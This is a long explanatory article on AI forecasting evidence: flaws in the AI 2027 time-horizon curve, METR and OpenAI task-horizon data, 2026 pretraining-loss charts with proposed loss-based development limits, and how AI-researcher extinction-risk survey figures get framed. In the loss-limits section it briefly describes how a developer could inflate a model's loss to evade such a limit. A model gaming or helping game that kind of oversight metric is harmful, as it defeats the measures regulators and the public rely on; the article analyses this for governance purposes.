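Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after about 27 months, or in summer 2027 for a forecast starting in spring 2025. The formula for this date does not include the starting horizon, so a model that started with a horizon of one millisecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same date.

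Solving for the number of doublings after t months gives the horizon itself:

H(t) = H0 × (1 − 0.15t/d)^(−4.27),

where H0 is the starting horizon and the exponent is log 2 / log 0.85. At t = d/0.15 the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. After that the bracket is negative, and the formula no longer gives a real number. When titotal put the year 2030 into the model's 10% version, the answer was an imaginary length of time.

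Each curve in the table starts at 15 minutes and takes four months to double for the first time. The table shows how many months each curve takes to reach longer tasks.

| Time horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each takes 10% less | Each takes 15% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| 8 hours | 20 | 16 | 15 |
| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 52 | 30 | 23 |
| Infinite | never | 40 | 27 |

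The three curves are less than three weeks apart at a time horizon of one hour, far too close to tell apart with METR's noisy data, but the first and last are more than two years apart at one working year. Anyone checking the fit to past models would have seen little difference between 10% and 15%, yet the choice moves the date when the curve reaches infinity by 13 months.

### What was wrong with the model behind it

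The simulations stop using the curve once AI reaches the horizon that a superhuman coder would need, so they never use an infinite value. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought nonsense output beyond a singularity was "an acceptable failure mode" (*Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*). The infinite point still distorts the results before the curve reaches it, because the curve squeezes large differences in horizon into a short time. Lifland put the horizon that a superhuman coder would need at ten years, while Nikola Jurković, the other main forecaster, put it at six weeks. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, the model's central estimate, the horizon takes 28 months to grow from six weeks to ten years. On the 10% curve, it takes less than eight months.

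A Reddit user showed the same weakness by changing the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, and the median moved only to 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings, but on the 10% curve any number of doublings takes less than 45 months. Mowshowitz agreed that this was a fault and suggested starting the speed-up only once horizons are minutes long. The model also treated the 10% as exactly known, though it was one of its most important numbers. Lifland's revised version gave it a range.

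AI 2027 argued that doublings would get faster partly because companies had been releasing models sooner after finishing them. But this is evidence against faster doublings. If GPT-4 was released seven months after it was finished and newer models are released after one month, release dates bunch together and progress looks faster than it was. Lifland dropped the argument, and Mowshowitz also agreed with titotal on it.

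The more serious argument is that long tasks need few skills that medium ones don't, so going from a week to a year might be half as hard as going from an hour to a week. titotal found this doubtful, especially for language models, which can learn from far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Mowshowitz found it plausible, reasoning that someone who can sustain a project for a year has already solved most of what makes a ten-year project difficult. Nobody has data on tasks that long. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily over most of METR's range, which gives the argument little support so far, though the argument was always mainly about longer tasks.

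The write-up also differed from the code in several places. It gave roughly 40% probability to superexponential growth and about as much to a curve it called exponential, but the code applied the allowance for AI-assisted research to both, so the "exponential" curve was superexponential too. Running that allowance backwards implies that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurković's own estimate of the help from AI tools was 3% to 30%.

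The authors preferred a second, more complicated method, which begins by forecasting when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. The appendix fits an S-curve to past scores, which gives an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027. The code did not contain that fit. Instead, Lifland had entered a range from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurković had entered one from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal first called this a falsehood, but withdrew the word and apologised after finding the ranges in a table elsewhere in the appendix. Lifland said the fit had informed the ranges and agreed that the text should have made the adjustment clear.

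For the S-curve, the forecasters assumed that scores would level off at 2.0, a third above their estimate of the best human's score. When a standard fitting program estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the result was about 0.5, which implied that AI had almost stopped improving. Lifland replied that this ceiling makes no sense when METR's own reference solutions score 1.0. That is a good reason to reject the automatic fit, but it also means the forecast depended on a judgement about the ceiling that could not be derived from the scores.

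Even a model without these faults would have had only 11 data points from METR to fit. titotal drew two superexponential curves through them that were almost impossible to tell apart over the range of the data. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months. The second curve was also one of a set of six, each with a reason for trusting some points over others. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from mid-2026 to 2035, or never. Lifland found the alternative superexponential curve less plausible than the one in the model, but agreed that the choice had been fairly arbitrary.

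### Whether a flawed forecast is still useful

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, awarded a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes, and apologised for the graph. Lifland had meant to replace the simplified curve with a real run of the model but ran out of time before publication. Nobody had compared the two beforehand. When Lifland later did, the graph's curve was barely within the range of the simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027.

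By then Alexander and Kokotajlo had posted versions of the graph with new models added. Kokotajlo described one new point as consistent with the superexponential prediction, but cautioned that it was much too early to tell. A point close to that curve couldn't support the forecast, because the curve did not come from the forecast. The mistake did not favour the authors. According to Lifland, the new models would have been slightly above a curve that matched the forecast, which would have been weak evidence for faster progress than they had predicted.

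They stood by their main conclusion that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and thought their model was the "least bad" of its kind. Lifland calculated that a reader who rejected every reason for doublings to get easier, but accepted the rest of the model, would still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%. The two at first expected the critique to have no significant effect on their median, but Lifland later added that it might.

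Mowshowitz defended the forecast by arguing that titotal had judged it by the standards of physics. People have to decide about careers, investments and laws even without a good model, and those who ignore a flawed forecast will usually rely on a guess that nobody has written down or checked. Publishing the model and its code had also allowed a stranger to find the mistakes. Mowshowitz thought the errors affected the dates more than the general picture, and accepted that the authors should have shown more uncertainty.

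In titotal's view, that picture of an open exchange missed that most people had encountered the forecast as a compelling story with impressive graphs, and that some were making life decisions based on what titotal called "shoddy toy models". One reader of Mowshowitz's reply argued that formal peer review comes before publication, whereas most people who will ever read *AI 2027* read it before the critique existed.

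The defence works for a forecast that people recognise as informed judgement. Lifland and Kokotajlo had thought about the subject longer than almost anyone, and their opinion was worth having. But the graph presented that opinion as the continuation of a measured trend, which is a more persuasive kind of evidence. A caption such as "a path consistent with our story" would have prevented most of the trouble. Lifland considered adding a prominent note to the forecast that many of its inputs were guesses, but worried that newcomers would then dismiss it as useless. He admitted that this worry might be motivated reasoning.

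### The curve against later results

When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, they found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. METR wrote in January 2026 that the growth it had measured over 2025 was consistent with historical trends. The authors had also been pushing their forecasts later. Lifland's revised model, public since June 2025, gave median dates for a superhuman coder of 2029 and 2030 under its two methods, and a 25% to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027. In December 2025 they published a rebuilt model with still later dates.

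Growth in time horizons then sped up. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and a time horizon of 27 hours at 50% success for the best public models on METR's new tasks. The AI 2027 team brought its dates forward during the year. Naam counts the team's recent updates among the forecasts that still predict a singularity, or runaway AI progress, fairly soon.

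The horizon has not returned to its old trend of doubling every seven months. It has doubled steadily every 3.6 months, which is still much slower than the growth on the 2025 graph. On a 15% curve, each doubling takes 15% of the time that remains before the point where the horizon becomes infinite. Twenty months after a start in spring 2025, fewer than seven months remain, so the horizon should now be doubling every month. Over the year to November 2026, it should have doubled every 1.9 months on average. The results are closer to the "new normal", one of titotal's six curves, in which the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 continues. That curve reaches Jurković's threshold for a superhuman coder in mid-2027 and Lifland's in mid-2029.

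The scenario's central mechanism, AI speeding up AI research, has gained some support. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. The Rundown AI adds that this was not a controlled experiment, and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

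### Task data from inside the companies

All these curves describe performance on benchmark tasks. In November 2026 Naam compared them with data that OpenAI and Google had released on how well AI does their employees' work. Each ratio below is a projected 80% time horizon divided by the one Naam derived from a company's data.

| Projection | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
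|---|---|---|
| Converted from the capabilities index, same model | 33 times | 41 times |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Converted from the capabilities index, best model on 1 September 2026 | 133 times | 177 times |

The last projection is 26.7 hours, so its ratios imply that AI can do 80% of tasks lasting about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either kind of projection. Naam did not blame the forecasters, who had lacked such data and had in many cases been "stunningly accurate", but argued that they should now update.

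Some of the gap comes from the projections. In the first and last rows, Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into time horizons, as other forecasters had done. METR had not measured those horizons. Its November figure of 27 hours is for 50% success, and in its earlier results a model's 80% horizon was between a tenth and a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. If that still holds, the best public models could manage roughly three to seven hours at 80%, well short of 26.7 hours. The first row implies about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's model, which fits METR's results much better, so 33 is a more credible ratio than 133.

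An addendum to Naam's article addresses three objections, including that the index might not be the best measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam could not include Anthropic because the company has not published data in comparable detail. Anthropic's possible lead matters most for the last row, which compares the best model from any company with work done by OpenAI's and Google's models. It matters much less for the first row, which makes a like-for-like comparison.

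The third objection is that some tasks are impossible. An employee may ask an AI agent for something nobody could do, for example because a file is missing or the request is based on a mistake. If a quarter of all requests were like that, no model could reach 80% success at any task length. People had completed most of METR's tasks, so the problem is smaller there.

### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI has published two accounts of this data. The first, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded in their sessions with researchers. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

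The second account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. Its success rates are for tasks that agents finished without human intervention. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Rates also differed widely between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models.

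METR's formula can turn these percentages into rough time horizons. Taking about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two bands gives the following:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same four percentages show fast progress at one threshold and very little at the other. The 80% figures are weaker because they extend the fitted curve far below the shortest tasks used here, although 16 minutes is not far from the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's figure. Naam's choice of 80% is reasonable for anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it, but it also makes the gap look much larger, and progress much slower, than 50% would.

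The two kinds of horizon differ in their tasks as well as their thresholds. METR gives every model the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period, so better models and better choices of task could both have raised the success rate. The change in the mix could also have lowered the rate, since OpenAI says that researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level work.

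The two sets of hours may also measure different things. METR mostly timed outsiders who were new to each task. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the company's code, its tasks would look much shorter than they would on METR's scale. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff. A difference that large would account for most of the 33-fold gap, leaving a factor of between two and seven for the greater messiness of real work.

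So the ratios don't measure an error in METR's chart, and "wrong", the word in Naam's title, is too strong. But they are good evidence that a horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean a company can hand over 27-hour jobs, which is a common misreading. OpenAI's own summary can be misread in a different way. In September the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that claim allows for human direction and sets no success rate. Twelve minutes and a few days are both fair descriptions of the length of task AI could do at OpenAI in 2026, depending on how much help it gets and how reliable it has to be.

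The model's threshold for a superhuman coder was as high as ten years because Lifland had tried to allow for the gap between benchmarks and real work. If the ratio of 33 held for longer tasks, a ten-year benchmark horizon would correspond to less than four months of work inside a company, and Jurković's threshold of six weeks to about one working day.

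## Reading a bend as acceleration: the 2026 training-loss charts

Benchmark designers have to choose tasks and decide what counts as success. Pretraining loss is simpler to measure, since it needs only text that the model hasn't seen, but AI companies usually keep the results secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Two days later, METR reported that the loss had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025.

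### What the loss measures

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers then test it on text they held back. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation: find the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results. This gives the loss, or log-perplexity:

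L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

If a model gave three successive correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. A perfect predictor would score zero. For a loss of L, e^(−L) is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token.

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

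| | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Outsiders could not have produced this series, because they rarely get to test a commercial model as it was before its later training and don't have OpenAI's code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. Pachocki defends the metric by arguing that most AI techniques merely harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor.

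The chart came with a proposal for companies to adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. As Kaplan summarises it, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone.

Setting limits of this kind requires knowing roughly what a model can do at each loss. The table gives only a few examples, all identified after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. OpenAI's expectations for 0.68 to 0.70 are therefore a guess based on a short history.

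### How METR found a sevenfold change

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines that meet at a break point. If the break comes at time c, the loss is

a − b₁t before the break, and a − b₁c − b₂(t − c) after it.

The usual way to fit such a model is to try many break dates, find the best slopes for each by least squares, and keep the date with the smallest total error. METR's break fell in February 2026. The loss declined by 0.022 per year before the break and 0.156 per year after it, a slope 7.1 times as steep. The typical probability of the right token grew by about 2% per year before the break and about 17% per year after it.

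A break chosen from a few points can change a lot with its position or with a single value. Take five invented yearly losses of 1.00, 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.90. A single straight line falling by 0.024 a year comes within 0.008 of every point. Two lines that meet at the fourth point fit perfectly, and the slope doubles from 0.02 to 0.04. Two lines that meet halfway between the fourth and fifth points also fit perfectly, but the slope triples to 0.06. If the last value had been 0.93, a break at the fourth point would have shown the decline slowing by half.

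Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because a single line is the case where both slopes are equal. Ordinary significance tests also exaggerate the evidence for a break when the analyst picked its date by searching the same data.

OpenAI's series is much stronger evidence than the invented one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, from March 2023. Within a year of GPT-5.2, the loss had dropped below 0.80. Several models contribute to that drop, and METR left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit, which was cautious because the last point strongly affects a slope.

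The ratio of seven is less certain than the bend because it comes from dividing by a very small slope. If the later slope stays at 0.156, an earlier slope of 0.039 gives a ratio of 4, and one of 0.016 gives about 10. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) on the Swedish news site Techkoll.

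The earlier slope also doesn't describe a steady decline. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by about 0.07 between late 2022 and early 2026, but it fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. If GPT-3.5 is dated to the launch of ChatGPT, that drop took less than four months, a faster rate than METR found for 2026. The loss was then flat for most of the next three years.

The exception is GPT-4.5, an unusually large model released in February 2025 that had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 had a year later. If the chart showed only models that set a new record for lowest loss, it would leave out GPT-5.2, and the early trend would run from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5. That trend would fall by more than 0.08 in 27 months, or over 0.035 a year, and the later slope would be less than 4.5 times as steep. Either chart is defensible, so the sevenfold figure depends on which models are plotted.

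### Progress, catching up or a measurement artefact

The models may have improved quickly in 2026 because OpenAI had fallen behind where it could have been. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of unused computing power all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition, and Spud dates from about March 2026, very close to METR's break. gw didn't claim to know this was the cause, but called it the explanation to beat and criticised METR for leaving it out.

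On this reading, the progress is real but the recent rate is temporary. The average over the whole period would be a better guide to the underlying pace. The loss fell from 0.99 in late 2022 to about 0.76 in 2026, or roughly 0.06 a year. Starting from 0.76, it would reach 0.70 in under five months at the 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, in about a year at the average rate, and in nearly three years at the pre-2026 rate. Pachocki thought a similar "avalanche" of pretraining advances was conceivable as soon as 2027, and another one would be hard to explain as a backlog. No straight line can continue for long. At the 2026 rate the loss would reach zero in about five years, which is impossible because no model can predict every token of new code with certainty.

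Mowshowitz relayed a concern that the chart might not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o in 2024. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and the average loss per token is 0.90, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 900 longer tokens and the model predicts the text equally well, the total is still 900 but the average rises to 1.00, which makes the model look worse.

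An uncorrected tokenizer switch in 2024 could have hidden some of the progress after GPT-4 and so exaggerated the bend in 2026, but it couldn't have produced the bend. If the new tokenizer had raised later losses by 0.03, the true decline before 2026 would have been about 0.01 a year faster than the chart shows, and the sevenfold change in slope would become roughly fivefold. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would avoid the problem.

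OpenAI acknowledged that its test sample was small, as Mowshowitz noted. This matters less than it would in an opinion poll, because every model is tested on the same text. A hard passage raises all the scores, so its effect mostly cancels out when models are compared. It could bend the curve only if it were especially hard for older models.

The possibility that the sample is unrepresentative is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI's sample comes from a single company's code. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) observed that researchers usually report loss on one body of text that mixes different kinds of language. They built a test covering 546 kinds of English text and code to show the differences between them.

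The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's chart could be an artefact of measurement, because developers have trained recent models with more focus on code. If a company doubled the share of code in its training text in early 2026, its models would get better at predicting code, and the curve would bend even if they had improved no faster at predicting anything else.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* has the most relevant evidence on Ord's concern. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on three mixtures of text (web, code and miscellaneous), all written after the models' training data ended. Scores on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the study's main result barely depended on which one Ivanov used. That makes Ord's explanation less likely, and Mowshowitz also doubted it. But each mixture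 combined three datasets, and scores on individual datasets sometimes agreed less closely. OpenAI's code is a single dataset, and the study did not include OpenAI's models. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing the same 13 losses on ordinary prose.

Raschka asked for a different addition, the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help test gw's explanation. The 2026 models would lie on the same curve as the earlier ones if they had only used much more compute, and below it if their methods were better.

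### Anthropic's curve and the capabilities indices

Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped that other companies would publish their losses too, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do so. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's curve. METR updated its article to say that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. The companies used different test data, so their losses can't be compared directly, but each company's loss can be compared over time.

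A second company's data show a milder bend, so a quirk of OpenAI's code sample is less likely to explain everything. The milder bend also fits gw's account quite well, because a company that had kept improving its pretraining would have had less catching up to do.

If the bend meant that AI abilities in general had started to improve several times faster, other measures should show a similar break. METR found none in Epoch AI's capabilities index or in its own equivalent, the METR Capability Index. In a research note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a reason. Models differ in how well they use long sequences of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem or correct a mistake. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. Most of the improvement in OpenAI's models may have come from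 this skill at some times and from better prediction at others. METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a type of publication that it reviews less thoroughly than its main reports.

Epoch AI found that growth in its index sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was flat. One of the index's four measures, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no such acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of those tasks and no outside tools, so they can benefit less from long outputs. OpenAI's acceleration therefore appears in 2024 on the index but in 2026 on the loss chart, and "AI is now improving seven times faster" is a misreading of the loss chart.

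### Loss as a limit on development

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan objected to relying on loss alone, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to Techkoll, Kaplan wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly raised models' scores on Epoch's index but barely changed their loss. Among OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, yet GPT-5.2 Pro solved 90.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with 5% for GPT-4o.

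Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Ivanov predicted each open-weight model's score on Epoch's index from its base model's loss and its release date. With the loss held fixed, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models had been improving by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued. Ivanov concluded that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies' models.

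The remaining progress might well be faster than that, because a company that had reached the limit would have good reason to move its researchers and computing power into reinforcement learning. The developers of the 19 models had faced no such limit. Ivanov warned about this, but added that halving the pace would be better than doing nothing and might even be the right amount of slowing.

Companies might also cheat by inflating a model's loss. In Ivanov's example, a model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to every token containing it, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, however capable it is. A real company would need a subtler trick, but the example shows that a capable model can have a high loss. Inspectors would have to examine how a company trained its model as well as the loss it reported.

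Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, at least for pretraining, while training compute, the measure that governments already use, does not. For that reason, one METR employee, writing personally, thought loss was "directionally much better than just compute." A limit that combined loss with tests of the finished model would cover more of what Kaplan worried about, and Pachocki's proposal had allowed for other measurements.

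### Redrawing METR's chart of Anthropic

METR had published another chart with a bend earlier that month, based on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capabilities index. It was part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and saw scores for unreleased models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, noted that METR's staff had neither asked for nor received access to try those models.

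Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where redactions affected them. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers had a chart of scores, some for models with names such as "Model 4". They could check the trend lines but very little of the reasoning behind them.

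dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw the chart in several ways, beginning with a version that had no lines at all. dprkay did not accuse METR of anything improper but thought the lines framed the data strongly. Another version treated Mythos, a new and much stronger family of models, as a sudden jump followed by a change of slope. METR's assessment had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration fitted the points quite well. The table compares dprkay's results with the alternatives that Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports from METR.

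| Models and trend line | Later growth compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, one bend (METR) | 1.9 times |
| Models from all developers (METR) | 1.4 times |
| METR's range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Jump at Mythos, then a new slope (dprkay) | 1.63 times |
| Same jump, new slope ten weeks later (dprkay) | 1.69 times |

Every version shows some acceleration, but a jump raises the scores once, while a steeper slope keeps raising them. Leaving out Mythos, the strongest model family, did not weaken the trend. The remaining models improved by 34.8 points a year, compared with about 29 on METR's line, perhaps because Anthropic was using Mythos to train them. dprkay noted that this couldn't last, since the remaining models would soon overtake Mythos.

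Some of the dots may also be near-duplicates. Two unreleased models share dates with public ones and score within 1.7 points of them, so dprkay took them to be different versions of the same models. If so, they add less evidence than two separate models would.

The choice of company also matters. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), separated the scores on Epoch's public index by developer. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. A chart of the best models from any company follows OpenAI after the first change and Anthropic after the second, but the rate of improvement across those models did not quadruple. nostalgebraist asked why Anthropic's bend couldn't be the same speed-up from reinforcement learning, a year later.

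METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, pointed out that growth in Anthropic's training compute had not sped up, which rules out faster compute growth as the explanation. It doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, because a company can shift existing compute to reinforcement learning. METR thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, but the details are redacted. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment gave a favoured explanation, which is described in the published text only as a "non-AI factor".

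## Turning opinions and incident reports into risk figures

Unlike training loss, the chance that AI will cause human extinction can't be measured, so charts of that risk plot people's opinions. The most widely repeated figure is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction. It comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in the summer of 2022.

### Where "half of AI researchers" came from

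AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 replied, some only in part, a response rate of 17%. In the questionnaire, AI Impacts warned of substantial uncertainty and asked for "current best guesses".

One question asked all respondents to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. The median probability for the worst outcome, "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%. About 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.

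AI Impacts also put more direct questions to random subsets of the respondents. One question was how likely "future AI advances" were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another was about the same outcome but specified a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) later reported a median of 5% from 149 answers to the first question and 10% from 162 answers to the second. A median of 10% means that at least 81 of the 162 respondents answered 10% or more, and these are the people who were later described as "half of AI researchers".

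Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who had warned about social media in the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*, made the statistic famous in their 2023 lecture "The AI Dilemma". A critique titled *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* quotes the version on Harris's website, that half of researchers see "a 10% or greater chance that humans will go extinct" because humans cannot control AI. This version leaves out disempowerment, which the survey also counted, such as a future in which people survive under the permanent rule of machines.

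Nirit Weiss-Blatt called the claim false in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. The lecture had wrongly credited it to "over 700 top academics and researchers", which is roughly how many people answered any part of the survey. But critics made an error too. *No, 50% of AI researchers* divided 162 by 4,271 and reported a response rate of 4%. AI Impacts had randomly chosen which respondents to ask, and most of the 738 weren't asked, so the 4% figure wrongly counts them as nonrespondents to the question.

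The presenter Lester Holt used a more accurate version on television. According to a transcript posted as *Video Link*, Holt said that nearly half of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome like extinction, which matches the 48% from the general question. Raskin then asked viewers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance it will crash and kill everyone.

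Nobody would accept such odds in ordinary engineering, as the analogy conveys. But aircraft engineers would be judging a finished machine from the records of millions of earlier flights, while the survey's respondents were guessing about systems that did not exist, in answer to a question that set no date. On average, the respondents also gave a 24% chance to an "extremely good" outcome and 14% to an extremely bad one, whereas the passengers in the analogy have nothing comparable to gain.

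### How the answer changes with the question

In October 2023 AI Impacts repeated the survey on a larger scale. It wrote to authors from six publication venues, reached 18,459 working addresses and offered $50 for taking part. It received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. One new question covered only the risk within the next 100 years.

| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
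|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | not reported |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar from inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | at least half |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

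The claim about half of researchers held up in a sample four times as large, but only for the question that had produced it. The other wordings gave 38% to 47%, so quoting the highest figure was a framing choice. The phrase "go extinct" was still wrong for every version of the question.

Some of these answers are inconsistent. Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in general, because the second includes the first. Yet respondents gave the first higher estimates both times. After the 2022 survey, AI Impacts suggested that this might be noise, or a known tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one. Noise now looks unlikely, because the two means in 2023 differ by 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2.

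The general question also produced a lower mean than the direct ones, even though it asked people to assume that very advanced AI will exist and allowed for bad outcomes other than extinction. Perhaps people assign less probability to the worst outcome when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes. The share who gave that outcome at least 10% fell by ten percentage points between 2022 and 2023, while the means on the direct questions hardly moved. A chart of the general question alone would therefore show researchers becoming much less worried in little over a year.

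Limiting the risk to the next 100 years lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4% and left the median at 5%. Either respondents thought most of the danger would come in that period, or many of them paid little attention to the time limit.

### One set of answers, four headlines

The choice of summary statistic matters more than any of this. Suppose nine researchers give these probabilities of extinction:

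0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 80%.

A newspaper could accurately report that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5%, using the median, or middle answer, or that the average estimate is about 13%, using the mean (118/9). It could also report that nearly half the researchers (four of the nine, or 44%) see at least a 10% chance, or that only one in nine (11%) puts the risk above 10%.

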